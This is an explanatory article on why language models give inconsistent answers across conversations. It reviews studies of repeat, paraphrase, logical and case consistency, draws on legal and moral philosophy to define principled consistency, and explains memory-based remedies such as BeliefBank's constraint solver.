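# Memory and cross-context comparison as remedies for inconsistency in language models

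## Why a language model's answers differ from one conversation to the next

Large language models, which power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A model may answer yes to a question in the morning and no in the afternoon, or give two users opposite answers at the same time. Researchers call this a problem of consistency. Some proposed remedies store a system's earlier answers so that later ones can be compared with them. Others link separate answers inside the network or compare them during training. Both approaches respond to the fact that a model answering in one conversation has no access to its other conversations.

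### How a model produces an answer

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights do not change in ordinary use. When a user sends a question, the software around the model assembles a *context*, which is all the text the model can read while producing one answer. It typically contains the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new question. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

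Write $\theta$ for the weights, $c$ for the context and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of an answer $y$. The probability of that answer is then

$$P(y \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A second conversation has its own context $c'$ and shares only $\theta$ with the first, so the first answer does not appear in the formula for the second unless some surrounding system copies it into $c'$.

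Answers can differ for two reasons. First, the software normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so even an identical context can lead to different answers. Developers can turn this randomness off by always taking the most probable token ("greedy decoding", or temperature 0), but this does not remove all variation. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) cites several studies in which hosted models varied at settings that should be deterministic. Second, the contexts differ, sometimes in ways the user never sees. Several works, including *Old Habits Die Hard*, examine the influence of the preceding conversation. Web search is another hidden difference. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, turning search on raised the share of inconsistent answers across repeated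 runs from 14.7% to 21.2% in the chat interface. On a second benchmark, about safety, search lowered the share in the chat interface but doubled it for programs that called the model directly.

Within one conversation, the model seems to remember earlier messages because the software resends the whole transcript with every new message. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) describes the chat page used to collect WildChat, a public set of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The page's source code shows that it passes only the model's name, the message history and some sampling settings to the model. Users had no accounts, and each new conversation started with no information from earlier ones.

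Some users assumed that the assistant could remember earlier conversations. O'Brien and colleagues screened 11,429 Python-related conversations and found 450 in which a prompt presupposed an ability the assistant lacked. In eight of the 450, the user referred to an earlier session as if the assistant could still read it; one asked for a reminder of a system message sent "earlier". This small count does not estimate how many users hold the belief, because logs don't show when a user assumes this without saying so, and a user who asks may only be testing the assistant.

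### Four kinds of consistency

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed research since 2019 and found no agreed definition of consistency. Researchers define the term to suit their own study or leave it undefined. Four senses need to be distinguished here because models fail at each for different reasons.

*Repeat consistency* means giving the same answer each time the same question is asked. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports a failure of it. When asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude 4.7 answered in one run that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and validation of the domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored 9 or above for quality, so someone who read only one would have had little reason to doubt it.

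A language model's answers usually differ between conversations because the model samples them at random from a range of probable answers. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI models number sequences with more than one valid continuation. For example, 7, 11, 15 can continue with 19 under one rule or a second 15 under another. The researchers asked for the next number in one context and the rule in another, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The two answers matched in 67% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers examined one model's probabilities, the valid alternatives to its answer usually still ranked above every wrong number, so random sampling will sometimes pick one of them.

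*Paraphrase consistency* means giving the same answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, as with "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" and "*Middlemarch* is the work of which author?" Rewording a question changes the model's context and therefore its output probabilities, so the answer can change even without randomness. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by using deterministic decoding and paraphrases that had passed two automatic checks for equivalent meaning. Across 13 mostly older models, average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but for up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across the paraphrases.

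Their results also show that gaps in knowledge contribute to inconsistency. GPT-3.5 answered 9% of the questions correctly on a hard factual test, with a mismatch rate of 22%. It answered 52% correctly on an easier one, with a mismatch rate of 16%, and 81% on school arithmetic, with a mismatch rate of 13%. When a model knows little, small changes in wording seem to make it change its guess. The mismatch rates on the factual tests probably understate this effect, because two different wrong answers are both marked "incorrect" and so count as agreement.

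Framing changes the emphasis of a question or the form of the choice without changing the facts. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgments. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found a yes–no bias. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models' advice depended on which option the question paired with "yes" and which with "no", a pattern the researchers did not see in people. 404 Media reported that the bias may come from the later stage of training, in which companies shape how a model behaves.

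*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports the highest figure of this sort. The study put three versions of each moral scenario to three small open models, translated the replies into formal logic and checked pairs of them for contradictions. Contradiction rates ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the scenario and the ethical theory. The top figure needs some care because the versions also brought out slightly different moral tensions, and a careful person might answer some of them differently too.

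*Logical consistency* means that a model's answers to different questions can all be true together. A model is logically inconsistent if it affirms that all birds have feathers and that a penguin is a bird, but denies that penguins have feathers. Gaps in knowledge cause such contradictions because independent guesses may conflict, but so does the model's working out each answer separately. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that models can answer a single question correctly and still give incompatible answers to several questions drawn from the same premises.

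*Case consistency* means deciding two cases alike unless they differ in a relevant respect. A model fails at this if it gives a man and a woman different sentences for the same theft in the same circumstances. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on Chinese criminal cases, changing one legally irrelevant detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial. They measured inconsistency as the share of cases in which a model's output changed, averaged across the details. All the models were inconsistent. Irrelevant details affect the output much as framing does, but some of the measured changes come from sampling instead. Hu and colleagues therefore measured bias separately, as a systematic shift in one direction, and found that more inconsistent models tended to be less biased.

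Human judges are an imperfect standard of comparison. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) estimates that most judges decide pairs of similar cases the same way 60% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Some of the differing decisions may be legitimate, because the cases were similar but not identical.

### What recent tests of current models found

Recent models are fairly consistent when the same prompt is repeated. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* ran 270 prompts ten times each on five models and found that the share answered consistently ranged from 89.6% (Qwen 3) to 97.4% (Llama 4). The standard was low, though, because a prompt passed if its runs were more likely to support one another than not, which presumably allows a few conflicting answers among the ten.

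Related questions cause more inconsistency. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (April 2026) tested 350 "families", each made of a base question and four logical reformulations. For example, one base question asks whether it is true that cats are mammals, and a reformulation asks whether it is *not* the case that this is *not* true. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of families. The second figure is bound to be lower because one wrong answer fails the whole family, but accuracy also varied by type of reformulation. The model answered 98.7% of passive-voice rewordings correctly, compared with 72.4% of contrapositives (which turn "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P").

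Letting the model reason at length before answering raised its family score to 85.4%. The larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% overall. Longer reasoning fixed its handling of stacked negations, but it now often replied that questions about "all" and "some" could not be determined, and those replies were always wrong.

Some shopping and booking agents use a language model to estimate what a person would pay for things, and then act on the estimates. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether such estimates, which have no answer key, agree with each other. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a short description of a person's preferences and asked two types of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One type asked for the most the person would pay for a single item. The other named two items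 with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person not to care which they got. They sent each prompt separately, with no earlier answer in its context.

The answers to the two types ought to fit. Suppose a model puts the person's limit at \$400 for flight A and \$450 for flight B, and both cost \$300. Then B is the better deal by \$50, and its price could rise by \$50 before the person stopped caring. In general, for items $x$ and $y$ at prices $p$ and $q$, the average answer to the paired question should equal

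$$[\,U(y) - q\,] - [\,U(x) - p\,],$$

where $U$ is the average stated limit. The audit made 48 such comparisons per model (16 pairs of offers, each under three descriptions of a person), with 15 calls for every question.

The two estimates disagreed in 41.7% to 87.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model. A comparison counted as a disagreement when the gap between two averages was too large to put down to chance, meaning its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The percentages therefore do not measure how often answers were wrong or how often conversations contradicted each other. A gap of only a few dollars can count, and more calls would make smaller gaps detectable. A model whose answers vary widely can also look better by this measure. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest detected disagreements, but also the worst fit of all on hotel prices. Disagreements matter more in practice when the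 two types of question favour opposite offers, because an agent would then book a different room or flight depending on how its designer had phrased the query. This happened in 2.1% to 12.5% of the comparisons (one to six out of 48).

Each estimate averages 15 calls, so sampling explains little of the disagreement, which comes from the form of the questions. People's stated prices also shift with the form of the question. The audit used a few hand-made examples and no human subjects, so it cannot show whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for.

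### Long contexts, persistent memory and retrieval

In everyday talk about language models, "memory" can mean three things. A *long context* lets the model read more text at once, but that text does not carry over to the next context. *Persistent memory* is a store that the system can read across contexts. *Retrieval* selects items from a store and places them in the context, and a stored item affects the answer only if it is retrieved. A store may hold documents, facts about a user, or the system's own earlier answers, and it is an *answer record* only if it holds the system's own answers.

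Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, list several general-purpose memory systems, including A-MEM, Mem0 and MemoryOS. Developers have mostly tested how well these systems retain and recall information, and Lee and Park found no tests of how the stored material affects the consistency of a model's reasoning.

Bagal and colleagues compared a long context with a persistent store. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 three questions about the same 1,000 customer comments, such as what the main complaints were, and repeated each question ten times. In one condition, the model received all the comments in its context and grouped them anew on every run. In the other, it queried a store in which a production system had already sorted each comment under lasting themes. They measured "theme churn" between pairs of runs, defined as $1 - 2M/(K_1 + K_2)$,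 where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the numbers of themes the two runs return and $M$ is the number that match. Two lists of five themes with one theme in common have a churn of 0.8.

Churn averaged 0.765 with all the evidence in the context and 0.104 with the store. With the store, the counts attached to matching themes did not vary at all. Reusing a saved classification therefore gave more stable results than putting all the evidence in the context. Because the store held classifications of comments rather than earlier answers, the study tested persistent memory but not a record of answers. Bagal and colleagues also stress that they measured stability, not correctness, and the system would repeat any errors in the original classification.

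### The argument for memory as a remedy

The case for giving a model access to its earlier answers rests on four premises:

1. Contradictions arise because contexts cannot see each other.
2. When a new question arrives, the system can find the earlier answer that bears on it.
3. The model will weigh that answer properly, or a solver will (a program that searches for a set of answers satisfying stated logical rules, as in the early system BeliefBank).
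4. Where the old answer and the new one conflict, the system will settle the conflict in favour of the better-supported one.

If all four hold, a system that records and consults its answers should contradict itself less over time, and the answers it keeps should be the better ones.

In the HTTPS example, the first premise implies that the two runs of Claude 4.7 disagreed because neither could read the other, and that they would have agreed, or at least noticed the clash, if one had read the other. The second requires the system to recognise that the old answer is relevant even when the next user asks a different question, such as whether the padlock in the browser means that a shop is honest. The third requires the system to treat the earlier answer as evidence of a certain strength, neither ignoring it nor copying it. Treating it as evidence also distinguishes repetition from principled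 consistency, which comes from applying the same reasons and for which the next section gives five tests. The fourth premise concerns the direction of the repair, since a system could otherwise reach perfect agreement by carrying its first mistake into every later conversation.

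## What would make consistency principled

Most definitions of consistency in language model research concern whether answers match or contradict each other. Novikova and colleagues found no agreed definition, but one term they list, "norm inconsistency", comes closer to the reasons behind answers. A 2025 study by Jain and colleagues uses it for applying different norms in similar situations. On the more common measures, a system that copies its last reply can score the same as one that works out each reply from the same reasons. This difference matters for memory because the easiest way to use a stored answer is to copy it.

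### Repetition, coherence, correctness and shared reasons

A model can easily repeat its answers, and repetition is worth little by itself. For *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021) trained several older language models to judge whether two sentences mean the same. They then checked whether the models' verdicts changed when the sentences were swapped or the labels in front of them were punctuated differently. One small model, Electra-small, answered "equivalent" to every pair. It was 100% consistent, and it was 68.4% accurate only because that share of the pairs was equivalent. A larger version of the model was 87.7% accurate but kept its verdict on only 92.6% of the swapped pairs, so choosing between the two on consistency alone would favor the less accurate model.

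Coherence is a relation among different answers, and it requires more than freedom from contradiction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, the beliefs in a coherent set also explain one another or lend one another inductive support. "The street is wet" coheres with "it rained last night," which would explain it, but not with "whales are mammals," even though both statements may be true.

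Coherentist philosophers hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Critics raise the *isolation objection*, which is that coherence relates beliefs only to other beliefs, so a set of beliefs could fit together perfectly, like the events of a well-plotted novel, and have no contact with the facts. Some coherentists answer with a comparison from C. I. Lewis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* recounts. Several agreeing testimonies in court can lead to a verdict even if none would be enough alone.

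The comparison works only if the witnesses did not confer, and the same condition applies to a model's answers. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) plotted 30 generated answers to each of four sample questions by similarity of meaning. Correct answers tended to cluster and incorrect ones to scatter, which suggests that agreement between separate answers is some evidence that they are right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise gives one of four wrong answers, each 10% of the time. If two runs are independent, the probability that they are right, given that they agree, is

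$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{0.36}{0.40} = 0.9.$$

If the second run can read the first answer and copies it, the two runs always agree but are right only 60% of the time, so their agreement is no longer evidence that the answer is correct. A system that shows a model its earlier answers therefore risks losing the evidence that agreement would otherwise provide.

Answers are correct when they match the world, but they can be consistent just by agreeing with each other. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers Marrakesh in both English and German when the correct answer is Rabat.

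Across models, greater consistency can even go with more errors. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce something with a stated property and then judge, under a new prompt, whether it had that property. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right option, then had to solve the rewritten question. For medical concepts, the researchers compared each model's self-agreement with how often it reproduced errors from a physician-validated catalogue. The more self-consistent models reproduced more of the errors, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions. In the fitted regression, the odds of an error are about three times as high at perfect self-agreement as at chance level.

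The researchers found this pattern when comparing different models, but not within individual models. Once they accounted for which model gave the answers, the regression coefficient fell from 1.116 to 0.147, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The link also weakened considerably when they dropped a single test, on answers with incomplete explanations, and some of the measured consistency may be a habit of saying yes. The study therefore gives little reason to think that making a particular model more consistent would make it less accurate, though it does give a reason not to treat consistency as a sign of reliability when choosing between models.

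A model applies the same reasons across cases if whatever counts towards an answer in one case counts equally wherever else it is present. Asking the model to explain its answers does not show whether it does this. Novikova and colleagues distinguish stable explanations from faithful ones, because a model may give the same explanation every time while something else produces the answer. Answers can also become more stable for causes that have little to do with reasons. Lee and Park had models sort each problem into facts, inferences and emotional or value-laden signals before making a decision, and repeated answers became more alike. They compared this procedure with a sham version and attributed about 45% of the improvement to imposing any structure at all and 55% to the content of the three categories.

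A more direct check is to change a feature that should affect the answer and see whether the answer changes, then change one that shouldn't and see whether the answer stays the same. The tester has to know which features should matter.

### Like cases, past decisions and revision

Legal philosophers have long worked on that problem. The traditional precept is "treat like cases alike", to which H. L. A. Hart added "and treat different cases differently" in the "Justice and Morality" chapter of *The Concept of Law*. Hart said the precept remains an "empty form" until someone establishes which resemblances and differences are relevant, because any group of people will be alike in some respects and different in others. For example, a homicide law that treated red-haired murderers differently from others would be as unjust as one that didn't distinguish the sane from the insane.

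Hart argued that when a judge applies an existing law, the law itself determines which differences between cases are relevant. Someone who criticises the law has no such guide, and people with different moral outlooks may never agree, although the law's purpose sometimes settles the question. For example, need is relevant to a law for relieving poverty. Both kinds of problem arise in testing language models for consistency. A shop's refund policy makes the date of purchase relevant and the customer's surname irrelevant, so a tester can check an assistant's refund decisions with some confidence. Moral advice has no such policy, so two testers may disagree about whether a model has treated like cases alike.

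Under Ronald Dworkin's theory of *law as integrity*, the state should act on "a single, coherent set of principles" even when its citizens disagree about justice (*Law's Empire*, 1986, quoted in Waldron's *The Rise and Decline of Integrity*, 2019). Dworkin compared judges to novelists who each add a chapter to a shared book and try to make it read like the work of one author. A judge's decision has to fit the earlier rulings. The judge must also justify those rulings by identifying the principle that puts them in the best light, as The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts* explains.

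*Foolish Consistency* (Peters, 1996) describes in detail Dworkin's main example, a "checkerboard" statute. A legislature divided over abortion permits it for women born in odd-numbered years and forbids it for women born in even-numbered years. Officials could apply this law without error, and a woman who asked twice would get the same answer both times. Most people would still object, because no principle justifies treating women differently by year of birth.

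The two legal scholars also discuss how much weight judges should give to past decisions that were wrong. Dworkin gave them some weight, though he allowed that justice could outweigh it. Peters argues that consistency between decisions is valuable only as a means to justice. If courts follow precedent strictly, one wrong decision leads to a whole line of them. He quotes Thomas Hobbes: "No mans error becomes his own Law; nor obliges him to persist in it." Waldron is more sympathetic to Dworkin, but he finds no explanation in Dworkin's later work of why equality requires judges to stay consistent with decisions they think mistaken, when they could apply better principles to everyone from now on.

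Hobbes's position is very persuasive for factual questions. If a model gave one user the wrong capital of Morocco, repeating the error to the next user helps nobody. Dworkin's position is stronger when an answer benefits or burdens people. If a shop's assistant gave one customer a generous refund yesterday and refuses another customer with an identical claim today, the second customer has some reason to complain.

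The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes John Rawls's method of that name, in which a person starts from moral judgments made in good conditions, looks for principles that would explain and extend them, and revises both the judgments and the principles until they agree. Even firm convictions are only "provisional fixed points". In the narrow version of the method, the person fits principles to the initial judgments and changes little. In the wide version, which Rawls endorsed, the person also considers rival principles and the arguments for and against them, and may give up some of the initial judgments. An answer record used only to bring new answers into line with old ones is closer to the narrow version.

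The philosopher Norman Daniels added a safeguard against circular support, the *independence constraint*. If a person accepts a background theory only because of a certain judgment, the theory cannot add support to a principle that already rests on that judgment. The same problem can arise in a record of a system's answers. Suppose a system answers that a medicine is safe, later infers from this that the medicine is safe for older patients, and then retrieves that inference as evidence that the medicine is safe. The record now contains two favourable answers, but the system has no more evidence than it started with.

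### Five tests

These ideas suggest a working definition: a system's consistency is principled to the extent that its answers depend on the evidence and on the features of the question that bear on the answer, and on nothing else. Write $A(q, E, M)$ for the answer to question $q$, where $E$ is the relevant evidence available to the system, including any held in its store, and $M$ is everything else in the store, including bare records of what the system said before. Then

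$$A(q, E, M) = A(q, E, M')$$

for any two stores $M$ and $M'$. Memory may change an answer by supplying evidence, but the mere fact that the system has answered before should make no difference. Five tests make the definition usable:

1. *Order.* The same questions in another order, with no new evidence, end in the same answers.
2. *Irrelevance.* Unrelated items in the store change nothing.
3. *Relevant difference.* Two cases receive different answers only where they differ in something that matters, and a difference that ought to change the answer does change it.
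4. *Correction.* When an earlier answer was wrong and the evidence shows it, that answer gives way, and so do the answers that depended on it.
5. *Transfer.* Consistency holds on questions with no stored counterpart.

In the order test, a tester gives several fresh copies of a system the same questions in different orders, then asks them all again and compares the final answers. Five questions can be arranged in 120 orders, so larger sets require testing a sample of the orders. The system may change its answers during the test, as long as its final answers are the same for every order. The test is stricter than Rawls's method, which does not assume that there is only one equilibrium.

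To run the irrelevance test, a tester might add notes about gardening to the memory store before asking a question about web security. Sampled answers vary even without the notes, so a single changed answer doesn't show that the notes had an effect. The tester has to ask the question many times with and without the notes and check whether the answers shift by more than they normally vary between runs.

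The second half of the relevant-difference test comes from Hart, who added "treat different cases differently" to the precept "treat like cases alike." Without that half, a system could pass by treating every case the same. To score the test, a tester must also be able to say which differences matter, which is the difficulty Hart found in the precept.

Correction is the only test that brings in evidence from outside the system's own answers, so it is the only one that addresses the isolation objection. A model with a single false belief in its weights could pass the other four. A correction should also change the answers that depend on the error, but no others. If a system concluded from its error about Morocco that the country's parliament sits in Marrakesh, it should give up both answers but keep its answer about the currency. Formal belief revision, a branch of logic, studies how to make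 such changes without giving up more than necessary.

The transfer test can use a set of related questions, with answers to half of them in the store. If consistency improves only on that half, the system is just repeating stored answers. If it also improves on the other half, that suggests the system has picked up something more general from the stored answers, such as a rule it can apply to new cases.

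None of the tests applies to requests where reasons do not favor one answer over another. A user who asks twice for a poem may well want two different poems, and Novikova and colleagues note that variation is useful in brainstorming.

### Four hard examples

An automated claims desk that answers "no" to every request for compensation would pass the order, irrelevance and transfer tests, because nothing affects its answer. It would fail the relevant-difference test, because a well-founded claim gets the same reply as a fraudulent one, and the correction test, because no evidence can change that reply. Hart described a similar legal system, in which nobody could obtain damages for wantonly inflicted physical harm. Such a system would be unjust even though it treated everyone alike. Always answering "no" to factual questions would also be logically inconsistent, because it would deny both that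 whales are mammals and that they are not.

To save computation, a cache stores replies and returns the stored one when the same question comes again. If it matches only identical wording, repeat consistency is perfect, even where the model alone would have guessed differently each time. The system also passes the order and irrelevance tests, because the model first answers each question without seeing the other questions or replies. But a reworded question goes back to the model, which may answer differently although nothing relevant has changed. The cache can also repeat a reply when the answer should change, as when "Is the shop open?" gets the same reply at noon and at midnight. A wrong reply stays in the cache until someone deletes it, and on questions outside the cache the system is as consistent as the model alone.

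A judge who stays faithful to a mistaken first ruling is a harder case. Suppose she rules that a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit to cover ordinary wear to a carpet, although the law forbids this. Later cases concern faded paint and scuffed floorboards. She sees no relevant difference from the carpet and rules for the landlord each time. Her consistency is much more than repetition, because she ignores irrelevant details, treats like cases alike by the standard she has adopted and extends her reason to cases that have no precedent of their own. But she fails the correction test if a tenant's lawyer shows her the law and she stands by the carpet ruling. She also fails the order test if she would have decided the paint case correctly had it come first, because all the cases would then have gone the other way.

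Her position changes if a higher court made the first ruling. As Peters notes, lower courts cannot overturn higher courts' precedents, so the judge has a reason to follow the ruling whatever its merits. A language model's earlier answer has no such authority unless someone grants it, as a company might by deciding to honour any refund its assistant has promised. The promise is then a new fact about the case, which a later answer should take into account.

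Changing an answer can also be a sign of good reasoning when the user supplies new facts. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is suitable for a headache, and the assistant says yes. The user then mentions taking warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks again. The assistant now says no, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. A measure that counts changed answers would record an inconsistency, but the relevant-difference test requires the change. A memory system that pulled the assistant back towards its first answer would raise its repeat consistency and endanger the user. If the user had mentioned only a new interest in chess, the same change would have failed the irrelevance test.

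### The objection that people fail too

People would not pass all five tests either, so it may seem unfair to expect a language model to. Jang and colleagues gave their sentence tasks to native English speakers, who kept the same verdict on 91.9% to 98.3% of the reordered pairs, depending on the task. Those rates are high, but the texts were short and the changes small. Judges often disagree on harder material, such as the similar court cases in the previous section. Rawls proposed his method partly because ordinary moral judgments contain "irregularities and distortions", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the wide version, in its pure form, impossibly demanding.

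The objection is right that models should not be required to score perfectly. The tests measure degrees of consistency, and someone deciding whether to use a model in place of a person should compare it with that person. A perfect score on repetition can be a warning sign, as it was with Electra-small. But consistency is still a good standard even though people fail to meet it. When two courts give very different sentences for the same offence in the same circumstances, people see a fault in the system and still believe that like cases should be treated alike.

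A judge's peculiarities affect the cases that come before that judge, but one model may answer millions of people, and a shared answer record could pass a single mistake on to all of them. Models are also easier to test than judges. A tester can clear a model's store, return the model to its starting state and ask the same questions in a different order, whereas a judge would remember the earlier cases.

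## Recording answers and repairing contradictions with a constraint solver

A system that records a language model's answers can use a separate program, a constraint solver, to compare them. The model answers each question as usual, and the solver then looks for contradictions among the recorded answers and changes some of them. As far as Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) knew, *BeliefBank* was the first work to combine a language model with an answer record and a solver in this way. It drew on older work, including truth maintenance systems, which were 1980s programs that tracked which conclusions depended on which assumptions.

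BeliefBank is now dated. Its language model, Macaw, was tiny by current standards and only classified simple sentences about animals and plants as true or false. Later systems differ from it mainly in where their constraints come from.

### Beliefs and constraints

BeliefBank stores each answer as a *belief*, which consists of a sentence, a true/false label and a weight between 0 and 1. For example, ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9) means the model labeled the sentence true with a confidence of 0.9.

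A constraint links the labels of two sentences and has its own weight. For example, the constraint "if X is a dog, X has a tail" has a weight of 0.8. If the record holds that a poodle is a dog but has no tail, the system applies a penalty of 0.8. To express that nothing is both a bird and a fish, BeliefBank uses two constraints of weight 1.0, one from "bird" to "not a fish" and the other from "fish" to "not a bird".

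A constraint *applies* when the record accepts its condition (the "if" part), and the record *violates* it when it accepts the condition but not the conclusion. With $A$ for the number of constraints that apply and $V$ for the number violated, the measures are

$$\tau = \frac{V}{A}, \qquad \text{consistency} = 1 - \tau.$$

Whether the answers are true makes no difference to this score.

### How weighted MaxSAT chooses which answers to change

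The solver should balance removing contradictions against keeping the model's answers. BeliefBank does this by treating each answer as an additional constraint, with the model's confidence as the penalty for overruling it.

This turns the task into a *weighted MaxSAT* problem. In an ordinary satisfiability (SAT) problem, a solver tries to mark sentences true or false so that every logical condition in a list holds. If the conditions conflict, this is impossible, and a MaxSAT solver looks for the best compromise instead. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) distinguishes hard conditions, which every solution must meet, from soft ones, which carry weights. The solver minimises the total weight of the soft conditions it leaves unmet.

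All of BeliefBank's conditions are soft, so a constraint can lose to confident answers. Write $l_i$ and $w_i$ for the model's original label and confidence on sentence $i$, $z_i$ for the label the solver gives it, and $w_c$ for the weight of constraint $c$. The solver looks for the labels $z$ that minimise

$$\text{cost}(z) = \lambda \sum_i w_i\,[z_i \neq l_i] \;+\; \sum_c w_c\,[z \text{ violates } c],$$

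where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the model's confidence counts against the constraints, and the researchers tuned it on separate data. Thirty sentences already allow more than a billion combinations of labels, so solvers use methods that avoid trying them all.

Suppose a model accepts three sentences: "a swallow is a bird" (0.9), "a swallow is a fish" (0.6) and "a swallow has gills" (0.7). These numbers are invented for illustration, and $\lambda$ is 1. Being both a bird and a fish carries a penalty of 2.0, because it violates two constraints of weight 1.0 each. Having gills without being a fish carries a penalty of 0.5.

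If the solver rejects "bird", it incurs a penalty of 0.9 for overruling the model and violates no constraint. If it rejects "fish", it incurs 0.6 for overruling the model and another 0.5 because the swallow would then have gills without being a fish, for a total of 1.1. The solver therefore rejects "bird", which has the lower penalty. The record is now consistent, but it falsely describes a swallow as a fish with gills.

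Suppose the system also queries the model about whether a swallow has wings, and the answer is yes (0.9). A new constraint adds a penalty of 0.8 for having wings without being a bird. The penalty for rejecting "bird" is now 1.7, while the penalty for rejecting "fish" is still 1.1, so the solver rejects "fish".

| Answers rejected | Cost before the question about wings | Cost after it |
|---|---|---|
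| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "Is a bird" | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| "Is a fish" | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| "Is a fish" and "has gills" | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Even then the solver keeps the answer that a swallow has gills, because the penalty for overruling it is 0.7 and the penalty for violating the constraint is only 0.5. Before the question about wings, the repaired record satisfies both of the constraints that apply, so its consistency is 100%. Afterwards it violates one of three, so its consistency falls to 67% even though the record is better.

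The fourth premise in the argument for memory was that a system will settle a conflict in favour of the better-supported answer. A MaxSAT solver favours the answer with more weight in the record. These are the same answer only if the model assigns less confidence to its mistakes than to its correct answers, or if its mistakes have fewer connections to its other answers.

Kassner and colleagues give a real case in which they did coincide. Macaw answered that a pine is a plant and also that it is a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have violated several other constraints, because Macaw had also answered that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

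### Feedback from earlier answers

The solver acts after the model has answered, whereas BeliefBank's other mechanism, *feedback*, adds three earlier answers to the context before the model answers a new question. Macaw wrongly answered yes when asked whether swallows have gills, but answered no when the context stated that swallows are not fish.

Kassner and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the three answers. One picked them at random from the recorded answers about the same animal or plant. The other used the constraints to pick the most relevant ones, meaning those that would clash most strongly with a yes or a no to the new question. For "Is a poodle an animal?", one such answer is "a poodle is a dog".

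It isn't obvious why reminding a model of its own answers should help, since the model could already produce them. The researchers could only speculate that a reminder may draw the model's attention to an important fact or settle an ambiguity, as when "a swallow has wings" makes clear that "swallow" means the bird.

### What the BeliefBank experiment found

The test covered 85 animals and plants, with 12,525 sentences labelled true or false and 2,612 constraints. Of these constraints, 1,836 were implications that the researchers selected from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense facts, and checked by hand. The other 776 came from 388 pairs of mutually exclusive categories. The researchers asked the questions in ten batches and scored the record after each one.

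They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of true sentences that a system accepts with the share of accepted sentences that are true. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true sentences, but only about 54% of the sentences it accepted were true. One of the false ones was "a poodle is a bathroom". After the tenth batch, the scores in percent were as follows:

| Method | F1 | Consistency |
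|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Feedback, random answers about the same animal or plant | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Feedback, most relevant answers | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver alone | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Solver and most relevant feedback | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The solver made the record consistent well before it made it accurate. After the first batch, consistency with the solver alone was 98.2%, but F1 was only 72.3, compared with 69.2 for Macaw's raw answers. F1 then rose with every batch, while consistency fell slightly. Likewise, in the swallow example, a few answers are easy to make consistent, but the solver needs more before it reliably rejects the wrong one.

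Feedback from random answers about the same animal or plant raised F1 by 8.5 points but did not change consistency. Reading earlier answers can therefore make a model more accurate without reducing its contradictions. Random answers about *other* animals and plants made no significant difference, which roughly satisfies the irrelevance test, at least on average.

In another run, the researchers collected Macaw's raw answers to every question, then asked all the questions again with the most relevant raw answers as feedback. F1 reached only 74.5, even though each question could draw on the answers to all the others. In the batch-by-batch versions, later questions drew on answers that earlier feedback had already improved, so the improvements could build on one another. In this experiment, the quality of the answers available as feedback therefore mattered more than their number.

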